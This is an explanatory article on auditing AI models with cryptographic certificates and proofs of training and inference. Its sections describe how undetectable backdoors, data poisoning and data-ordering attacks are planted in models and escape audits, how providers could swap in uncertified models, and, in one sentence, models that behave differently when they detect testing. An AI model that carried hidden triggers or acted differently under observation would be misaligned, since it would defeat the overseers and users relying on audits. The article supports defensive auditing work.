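The researchers trained a grid of 1,152 image classifiers and compared this score with the generalisation gap, here the difference between a model's error on test data and on training data. The score ranked about 86% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 79% for the best older measure they tested.

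One experiment shows why an auditor might want to measure directional sharpness alongside an ordinary test. The researchers picked 100 test images on which a good model and a model trained on partly mislabelled data both scored 90%. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the good model scored 88% and the other 75%. The faulty model's directional sharpness was about 3.5 times the good model's, so this measure distinguished the two models when the 100-image test did not.

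The proof also takes much less time than a proof of training. For VGG-11, the image network in Kaizen's tests, the paper estimates 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours (over 13 years) to prove a full training run. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's published times.

The certificate proves only the score, and the link between the score and performance on new data has been observed only in the models tested so far. The supporting theorem assumes that the model is close to a point of lowest error and behaves almost linearly around it. Under those assumptions, sharpness stays limited if the point is stable, and exponential growth in sharpness shows that it is unstable. The theorem doesn't prove that a model with a low score will do well on new cases, and it provides no equivalent of the t + 2δ guarantee.

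The method also assumes that the training data is genuine, for instance because a credit bureau signed the records. Luck and colleagues' attacks work by forging that data, and a provider that did so would also calculate the score on the forged records. An auditor who can draw fresh applicants after the commitment gets a stronger guarantee and doesn't have to trust the training data.

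## Can a certificate rule out rare, hidden or changed behaviour?

A certificate can rule out rare or hidden behaviour only if it covers every input that could trigger it, and test results never do. If one input in a million triggers a behaviour, 10,000 random tests miss it with probability

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

If a behaviour appears in about one request in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Proving that many results at *zkLLMPoT*'s fastest speed would take almost four years. A service with 100 million requests a day would show the behaviour about 100 times a day.

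Doctors face the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions their rule of three: after n cases without a complication, they can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could therefore still be as high as three in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate in the example.

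Testing safeguards separately gets round this only if their failures are independent. Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Each then fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, multiplying the two rates would show that both fail together at most about once in a million uses. But one odd input may well defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that doesn't assume independence, and under it the 6,000 tests show only that both safeguards fail together less than once in 2,000 uses.

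Another option is to extrapolate from tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted answer, even if that probability is tiny, and uses the highest estimates to predict what will happen across far more questions. The method assumes that future questions resemble past ones. It also can't predict a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger, because ordinary questions give no hint of it.

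### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody planted and can trigger at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

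Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every test T that answers 1 or 0, the difference

|Pr[T(honest model) = 1] − Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1]|

must be negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

In the black-box version of their theorem, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs but can't see the weights. An undetectable backdoor then exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody without the backdoor's key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An auditor can hardly reject the assumption that one-way functions exist, because the commitments in her certificates depend on it too.

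In the white-box version, the tester sees all the weights and training data but still can't tell the models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of network with one hidden layer, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model's weights don't follow.

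*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks, so a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who can inspect the weights. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Under these conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether a network has the backdoor. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. For language models, the known white-box results rely on a form of obfuscation that is too slow to use.

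An auditor with a zero-knowledge certificate can't see the weights, so the black-box theorem applies whatever kind of model the provider uses. An accuracy or fairness audit is an efficient test, so a backdoored model would pass it about as often as an honestly trained one.

A sound proof about every input in a region rules out backdoors triggered there, but the white-box theorem limits such proofs. If an efficient method could certify honest models in regions that include the altered applications, the auditor could use it to distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which is impossible under the theorem. For the networks the theorem covers, any efficient, sound method must therefore fail to certify nearly all honest models in those regions too.

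### What a proof of training adds

A proof of training stops the provider from editing the weights after training, but the provider can plant the white-box backdoor without doing so, by running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers. If the statement being proved lets the provider supply those numbers, the proof for the backdoored model is valid. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the checker supply them, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several parties generate them together. Choosing the seed jointly prevents the provider from planting the backdoor this way.

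The provider still chooses the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so their share of the data shrank as the datasets grew. A proof of training would be valid for all of these models, including those with backdoors.

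However, a backdoor that comes from the training data is harder to hide cryptographically. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the backdoor's secret trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels. If a model can learn this rule in training, an investigator with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

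Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the investigator both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes the investigator can see the weights and has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. An auditor with a zero-knowledge certificate usually has neither. The theorem also doesn't cover training examples the attacker has optimised to carry the secret. So a proof of training with a joint seed rules out some of the best-hidden backdoors, but the auditor may still fail to find a simple one.

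### The order of the data

Training on the same records in a different order can produce different weights. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record's value. If the values are 2 and then 6, the weight moves to 1 and then 3.5. If 6 comes first, it moves to 3 and then 2.5. A proof that D contains only harmless records doesn't show which order the provider used.

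In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) cut a CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31% by changing the order of individual training pictures. Reordering whole batches lowered it only to about 79%.

They also planted a backdoor by choosing which genuine pictures the model saw at each step. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model, and 68% if not, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered pictures. The results varied widely between runs.

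The order of training examples can also help a model learn. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on a problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed value. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while reshuffling the same examples on every pass gave 0.30% after 5,000 passes. LeDoux warns that no audit of the examples themselves would reveal such an influence. But this result comes from one artificial task, and *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found only a modest loss of accuracy when an attacker arranged a short opening stretch of the training data.

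When public random numbers set the order of the training data, as in ZkAudit, the provider can't choose it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses such numbers to make training records harder to forge. With 50,000 records in batches of 100, a forger could choose from only 500 batches in each pass, instead of every possible combination of 100 records.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model with 1.61 billion weights. A published seed and the list of data files fully determine the order of its training data. Anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches bit for bit. The model isn't secret, so outsiders can also search its data for malicious documents.

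### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their defence against undetectable backdoors to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone needing to see them. The user works out the answer for an applicant from the model's answers to other, random inputs, instead of trusting its answer for that applicant.

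Suppose a model sets interest rates, and the correct rate is 2 + 10x per cent, where x is the applicant's debts on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with debts of 0.5 should pay 7%, but uses a backdoor to get 1%. The user asks the model about debts of 0.7 and 0.9 and gets 9% and 11%. The straight line through these answers gives 7% at 0.5. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects the result against a few false answers.

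This requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check on a random sample. The correct answers must also follow a known kind of pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for cases where the answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Their proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, which is rarely true of data on loan applicants.

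The basic linear method also magnifies errors. To get within 0.1 percentage points of the right rate with 20 features, the model must be within 0.00025 points on most inputs. Another version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the real data isn't malicious.

No such method can work for every problem. If the right answers follow no pattern, the answers for other applicants give no information about this one, and removing the backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. These methods don't yet help with language models, because the correct reply to a prompt isn't a simple function of its words. For simple scoring models, though, they need only the model's answers, so the provider can keep the weights secret.

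An older defence averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. According to the 2022 paper, this defence works only if the random changes are larger than the attacker's, and an attacker who knows the size of the random changes can prepare for them.

### Changes after certification

A true statement about fixed weights and a fixed list of cases stays true, but it can become irrelevant if the cases, the model or its surroundings change.

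A model's error rate can rise without any change to the model if the people it assesses change. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 3% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error is 3.9%. If that share rises to 40%, the overall error rises to 6.6%. A certificate that the error was below 5% on last year's audit set is still true, but it doesn't cover current applicants. If the lender advertises an error below 5% for them, that claim is now false.

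Such shifts are hard to measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For many of them, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next model. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so changes in what users asked may not be the only cause.

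Williams and colleagues also tried to predict misbehaviour by having a new model answer recent real conversations before its release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

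*EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave differently in real use if it can tell when it is being tested. A certified test result would then still be true, but largely irrelevant to how the model behaves in real use.

Fine-tuning published weights creates a new model with a new commitment. The old certificate remains valid only for the old weights. The proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can link the two commitments by showing which procedure produced the new weights from the old ones. It doesn't show that the old model's test results hold for the new model, so an auditor who relied on the old model's refusal rate has to measure the new model's.

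Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a provider can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary training steps can't change it. Users would notice if fine-tuning left the whole model unchanged. But most natural versions of the black-box backdoor also survive ordinary training, and a user might not notice that the backdoor is still there.

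New system prompts, tools and memory change a model's input but not its weights. In y = f(θ, x), x includes everything the model reads, so a refusal rate certified with one system prompt remains true for that prompt but doesn't apply to another. A proof about a region of inputs also doesn't apply if the new prompt moves the input outside that region. An exclusion certificate remains true but matters less once the provider adds a search tool.

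The provider could commit to the system prompt and the list of tools along with the weights. The public statement would then identify the exact configuration, and a user could see when the one in use no longer matched it. Memory is harder to commit to because it differs between users and grows with each conversation.

A statement about the present, such as "the model now in service has commitment c", can become false, so the provider has to keep proving it as users receive answers.

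### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proofs of safety to go much further. They argue that people should build powerful AI systems only with mathematical guarantees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small neural network that had learned to add. His team used software to turn the learned method into ordinary Python code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data.

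The guarantee covers the code, so people would have to run the code instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can be extended. He wants the law to ban human-level AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of drugs that lack them.

Dalrymple and colleagues made a broader proposal in 2024, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Developers would combine a mathematical model of the world with a precise definition of acceptable effects, then prove that the AI system stays within that definition. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) supports this direction with an argument from logic. It defines a program P as safe if

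for every input x and every number of steps s, P does not violate the safety rule

A proof can establish that a program never becomes unsafe, which no finite set of tests can do. For example, it can show that the program starts safe and that no step makes it unsafe. Such a proof would also rule out rare triggers and hidden backdoors.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs need a complete set of symbolic rules, which exists for software but not for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson also doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

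Omohundro agreed with most of these points in a reply to the post but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so the slow spread of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to the future. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs for famous mathematical problems, which supports his expectation about mathematics. But Dickson's main objection is about knowledge of the world, which skill at writing proofs doesn't provide.

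Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals involving biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe, partly because systems restricted in this way couldn't compete.

A newer paper, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, lists four conditions for a proof to guarantee that a deployed system is safe. Two of them are that the program that checks the proof is sound and that the mathematical definition of safety captures what people mean by it. The paper also notes that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given formal system.

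*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports a related limit: a fixed system of rules can't prove every true case once the cases contain enough information, however much computing power is available. Neither result makes the programme unworkable, because developers don't need to prove every safe system safe and can choose designs that are easier to prove safe.

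*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software around the model instead of the model itself. The software checks each action before carrying it out, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights, training or prompt. The proof covers a formal description of the software and doesn't extend to timing, hardware faults or several processes running at once. It also can't cover truthfulness or deception, which depend on what the model's words mean.

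For example, a lender could prove that its software never pays out more than $10,000 without an employee's signature. The guarantee would hold even if the loan model had an undetectable backdoor. But an applicant who knew the backdoor's trigger could get a $9,000 loan that the model should have denied.

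## How can a user know that the certified model is the one answering?

A user can know that the certified model is answering if the provider sends a proof of inference with the answer, and the proof refers to the same commitment as the certificate. This is practical for a lender with a small credit model. For a large language model, the proof takes about 70 to 95 times as much computing as the reply, so a provider would probably prove only a sample of its answers or offer a weaker check.

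Suppose the lender has proved that the model behind the commitment c meets the five-point rule, but then installs a different model on its servers. The certificate is still true, but the model it describes never decides anyone's application.

Companies that serve language models may be tempted to do the same. *NANOZK*, which describes a system that proves a language model's computation layer by layer, mentions providers that swap in a cheaper model, round the weights coarsely or return a stored reply. Pogorelec adds that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

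### Linking the answer to the certificate

The lender publishes the commitment c, and the auditor signs it along with the certificate. An applicant then sends her application x, and the lender returns its decision y with a proof that c = Commit(θ; r) and y = f(θ, x). The applicant checks the proof against the c in the auditor's certificate. If she used a c sent with the decision instead, a lender with two models could send her a valid proof for the uncertified one.

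Suppose the certified model calculates 2·income − debts and approves scores above 3. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 scores 4, so it approves her. But the lender's server runs a different model, which calculates income − debts, gives her a score of 1 and refuses her. To prove the refusal, the lender would need weights that open c and give her a score of 3 or less. The only weights it knows that open c give her a score of 4, so it can't prove the refusal.

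If a lender refused an applicant using another model, and the certified model also refused her, the lender could run the certified model afterwards and produce a valid proof. The proof would show the certified model's answer, but not which model the lender consulted first. This would not harm the applicant, because the certified model would have given her the same decision.

The certificate and the proof of inference may contain different commitments to the same weights. One FlashProve commitment covers about 16 million requests, so a service with 100 million requests a day would need a new one roughly every four hours. The provider would then have to prove that the new commitment c′ contains the certified weights:

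c = Commit(θ; r), and c′ = Commit(θ; r′)

A user cannot get proof that the certified model is the one answering if the auditor certified one version of the weights and the provider serves a more coarsely rounded one. The auditor would have to repeat the tests on the version in service.

Even a complete link proves only where an answer came from. If a certified language model cites a court case that does not exist, the provider can prove that the reply came from that model just as easily as for a correct one. If the lender's file wrongly gives the applicant's income as 2, her score falls to 2, and the lender can still prove that the refusal came from the certified model. She can discover the mistake only if she sees the input x in the statement.

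### Proving a whole reply

A language model runs once for each token it writes, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. Proving each run separately would be wasteful, because a single run over the prompt and the finished reply gives the model's prediction at every position. This works because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it. The provider proves this one run, then proves that each prediction matches the token that follows. If someone changed "refused" to "approved" in the reply, the model's prediction would no longer match the reply at that word.

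*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence instead of reproducing the whole process of writing it. Gailly and colleagues describe it as the first efficient system to prove every token of a reply. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier attempt to stop providers from secretly using smaller models, but Gailly and colleagues say it was a partial implementation for a single token. They say zkLLM, from 2024, covered only certain components, such as the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Its proving time of up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights therefore can't be compared with the time for a full reply.

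DeepProve and FlashProve both report how many tokens they can prove in a given time:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 |
| FlashProve, one request at a time | Llama 4 Maverick | About 1,040 |
| FlashProve, 24 requests at a time | Llama 4 Maverick | About 6,700 |

The hardware may differ, and DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work. But Maverick is much larger than the other two models, so FlashProve's lead is probably real. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, compared with 17 seconds for FlashProve's.

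Comparing predictions with tokens is simple if the model always picks the most likely token. Most chatbots pick at random among the likely ones, so a provider that controls the random numbers can generate many replies, each with a valid proof, and send the one it prefers. If 1% of replies recommended the provider's own product, 100 attempts would produce at least one such reply 63% of the time. In Sable, the client's random number prevents this by leaving the provider only one possible reply.

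### What FlashProve can do

Maverick, an open model from Meta, has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover's work depends on the smaller number. The prover loads the weights in segments, so it needs only one H100 (a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory) and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

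The speed usually quoted for FlashProve, 110 tokens per second, is for proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request of 1,024 tokens takes about one minute, at 17 tokens per second. In either case, the user can read the reply before the proof is ready. A loan applicant can wait for the proof, but a program that acts on replies immediately may act before the proof is ready.

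The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is about 900 times faster even with a single request, though hardware may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic compared the processor time needed for proving with that needed to serve Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Proving took 72 times as much overall and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. If a provider proved every reply, it would need dozens of extra processors for each one it now uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting, predicts that the gap will keep closing and calls real-time proofs for the leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

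The vLLM service used 8-bit floating-point numbers, while FlashProve used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. A provider can't always add proofs to its existing service, because versions of a model that are rounded differently produce different replies. At Sable's agreement rate of 86.3% per token, two versions would produce the same 20 tokens only about 5% of the time if their disagreements were independent. To be sure its proofs match its replies, the provider has to generate the replies with the version it proves.

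Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, so a long document wouldn't fit. Attestable, a startup launched in August 2026, has announced a limit of 16,000 tokens. Its system also uses whole numbers for matrix products. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company describes its speed measurements as alpha results.

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. They also show that a slow Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Users would normally run a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the Lean one on every test proof.

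According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them. The prover isn't formally verified. An error in it shouldn't get a false statement past a sound verifier, but it could leak information about the weights, so a faulty prover is a greater risk to the provider than to the user.

### Proving one answer in a hundred

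Since proofs take so much processor time, a provider could prove only a random 1% of its answers. At FlashProve's ratio, this would still add 70% to 95% to the processor time the service uses. Proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10%.

Random checks on answers work like random replays of training steps. If each swapped answer has a 1% chance of being caught and the provider swaps the model for k answers, the chance of catching at least one swap is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 63% for 100 swapped answers and 95% for 300. A service with 100,000 answers a day that used a cheaper model for 1% of them would swap 1,000 a day, and its chance of going undetected for a day would be about one in 23,000.

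Single users get much less protection. If a cheaper model answers all 50 of a customer's questions, random checks would miss the substitution 60% of the time. A lender that uses a different model for one applicant has a 99% chance of not being caught. Anyone with a lot at stake in one answer should therefore be able to demand proof that the certified model produced it.

The auditor has to choose which answers to check after the provider has sent them, because otherwise the provider could use the certified model only for those answers. The provider also has to sign each answer so that it can't later submit a different one for checking. If the provider fails to prove that the certified model produced an answer the auditor picked, the auditor has to count that as a failed check, whatever the reason.

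Fines can make up for a low chance of detection. If a provider saves one cent each time it swaps in another model for the certified one, and has a 1% chance of being caught each time, swapping loses money on average once the fine exceeds one dollar per detected swap. This assumes that the provider only wants to save money. A fine may not deter a provider that wants to mislead one particular user.

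### Fingerprints and partial checks

Other methods check every answer with little computation but give a weaker guarantee. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The provider sends a short fingerprint of them with its reply. The checker runs the model over the same text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

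TOPLOC fingerprints a model's activations with a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar numbers. Because of rounding, two machines running the same model might calculate an activation as 8.31 and 8.29, and ordinary hashes of those numbers wouldn't match. The simplest locality-sensitive hash would round both to 8.3. A different model should produce activations that are much further apart.

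The checker needs the model's weights to verify a TOPLOC fingerprint, so TOPLOC suits open models better than secret ones. A matching fingerprint also shows only that somebody ran the model over the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the reply, then run the certified model over it once to get the right activations. This takes less compute than writing the reply with the certified model, which has to run again for every token. To catch this, the checker also has to test whether the certified model would plausibly have chosen those words.

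*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides test tokens in the user's prompt. It requires a form of private inference, in which the provider runs the model on an encrypted prompt it can't read. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that they don't affect the rest of the prompt. At every position, the model returns a score for each possible next token. The user compares the scores at the three test positions with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the provider's chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 177,000.

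Pal and colleagues added up the differences in the scores for two families of models. The total was at most 10.9 for honest reruns, which differed because of rounding. It was at least 3,499 when the weights were rounded to 8 bits, and at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates honest reruns from altered models in all these tests.

However, a provider can skip part of the prompt. If it leaves out one token at random, it has a 97% chance of passing the check, because that token is unlikely to be one of the three test tokens. The method also needs public weights, and private inference is slow. Still, for one run of a model with 7 billion weights, a variant of the method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system Pal and colleagues compared it with.

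*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to an ordinary proof. The provider puts all the intermediate numbers of a run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input, and the provider opens the few numbers along it so that she can check that each follows from the previous layer. This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, though the proofs are somewhat larger.

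A provider that falsified a single number would almost certainly escape detection, because a random path would rarely pass through that number. Anchuri and colleagues rely instead on a statistical property of neural networks: if two models behave differently, their intermediate numbers should differ in so many places that a random path is likely to reveal the swap. Their experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B support this. The attacks they tried all failed, though a cleverer one might succeed.

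Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for large services, where repeated checks make detection more likely, and for providers that face penalties.

They also describe a version in which two competing servers run the same model. If the servers disagree, the checker asks for their results halfway through the computation, then halfway through the part where the disagreement began, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, about 20 rounds are enough to find the first step on which they differ, and she checks that step herself. She gets the right answer as long as one server is honest.

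### Hidden instructions, filters and routers

A chatbot's input usually contains more than the user's message u. The provider adds a system prompt h, which the user often can't see, so the statement becomes

c = Commit(θ; r), and y = f(θ, h, u)

If the instructions h are part of the witness and the provider can choose new ones for every reply, the proof guarantees very little. The provider could write "Reply with exactly this sentence", followed by any text it wants the user to read. The certified model would probably output that text, and the proof would be valid. A design that keeps the instructions secret, as Song's FlashProve-Next does, therefore has to tie them to a commitment that the provider can't change from one reply to the next.

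Some of the hidden text, such as the date or the user's name, has to change, so the provider could commit to a fixed template and show each user what it filled in for them.

Filters cause a different problem because they work outside the model. If a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the model never runs and there is nothing to prove. If a filter replaces a harmful reply with a refusal, the proof for the original reply doesn't match the text the user receives. Since many filters are small neural networks, a provider could commit to the filter too and prove the whole sequence. Without such a proof, the user can't tell whether a refusal came from the certified model, a filter or an employee.

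If the statement leaves out the filter, the provider can also switch the filter off without invalidating any proofs. An evaluator might have found that the service refused 99% of dangerous requests, mostly because of the filter. Without it, the model would answer many of those requests, and each answer would come with a valid proof of inference.

Some services use a router to send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If each model has its own published commitment, the proof shows the user which one answered. The provider could instead put all its commitments into a Merkle tree and prove only that the model that answered matches one of them. That would be enough for a regulator who wants to know that a company serves only approved models (one of the uses Anthropic suggests), but not for a customer who paid for the large model and needs to know which one she got.

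An independent reseller may also stand between the user and the provider. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes resellers that pass encrypted prompts to trusted hardware. A reseller can't forge a proof of inference, so the user needn't trust it to pick the right model. But a reseller that can read the prompt can shorten it to save money. The user will notice only if she checks the proof against the message she sent, rather than the one the reseller passed on.

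## What must still be trusted when the proof is valid?

When a proof is valid, an auditor still has to trust the mathematics and software behind it, the whole-number copy of the model that the proof covers, and the people who supplied the data and wrote the rule. Trusted hardware removes the need for some of this trust, but the auditor then has to trust a chip maker and anyone who can open the machine.

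### The mathematics

Every proof about the lender's model refers to its commitment c, so a sceptical auditor would start there. Some systems commit with hash functions and others with elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points that can be added together, so a point G can also be multiplied by a whole number. Multiplying is easy, but on a well-chosen curve nobody should be able to work out the number from the result. To commit to a weight θ, the lender picks a random number r and publishes

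c = θ·G + r·H

where G and H are public points. H is a multiple of G, but nobody is supposed to know which. If the lender found out that H = 5·G, then c would equal (θ + 5r)·G. A weight of 7 with r = 2 gives 17·G, and so does a weight of 2 with r = 3. The lender could use one weight in the audit and the other for real applicants. Its secrets would stay safe, because every possible weight fits c with some r, but the commitment would no longer bind it to anything.

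In some proof systems, whoever generates the public values learns a secret number that could be used to forge proofs. Balan and colleagues note that such systems need either a trusted party to do the setup or several parties to do it jointly. In a well-designed joint setup, the secret stays safe if at least one participant deletes her share, so the auditor can protect it by taking part and deleting her own. So-called transparent systems don't need a secret setup.

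Elliptic curves became a more urgent concern in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. According to a New York Times report cited by Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that the weakness affects only one version.

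The Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, though ordinary wallets are safe. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, which some model certificates also use, so some certificates may well share the weakness. An auditor should ask which elliptic curve, if any, a certificate depends on.

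If the curve is weak, the lender has to make a new commitment and the auditor has to repeat the audit. A proof that the old and new commitments contain the same weights wouldn't help, because a lender that can open the old commitment in two ways could prove that it matches almost any model.

Commitments that use only hash functions, like Sable's, avoid elliptic curves, and the AI-found attacks of 2026 give little reason so far to doubt hash functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) points out that the AES attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and thinks it may be more significant that the model found nothing stronger. This is mildly reassuring because hash functions belong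 to the same branch of cryptography as AES.

Proofs that use only hashes also rest on assumptions. The checker opens a few random positions in the prover's encoded data, and how many she needs depends on how much each opening reduces a cheating prover's chance of passing. In one typical setting, mathematicians have proved that each opening roughly halves that chance, while under an optimistic conjecture each would divide it by four. After fifty openings, the chance would be about 2^−100 under the conjecture, but the proven bound guarantees only that it is no more than about 2^−50. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found attacks that affect settings used in practice. Settings with a proven bound avoid relying on the conjecture, but they make the proofs longer.

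Many designs meant to resist quantum computers use another kind of mathematics, lattices. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in published constructions, most of which involved lattices. Eight failed, including a commitment that could be opened to any message and so did not bind the person who made it. The agents did not break the underlying hard problems. The mistakes were in how the designs used them, for instance by allowing a multiplication by zero that erased the secret. An auditor should therefore prefer designs that many people have already tried to break, even if a newer one relies on the same hard problem.

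### From the design to the software

Most certificates also rely on the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover derives the auditor's random choices from a hash. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this step can make a widely used proof system accept a false statement.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. In the blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considers the circumstances highly contrived and expects no practical attacks. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) are more worried because some blockchain networks depend on the same kind of proof system.

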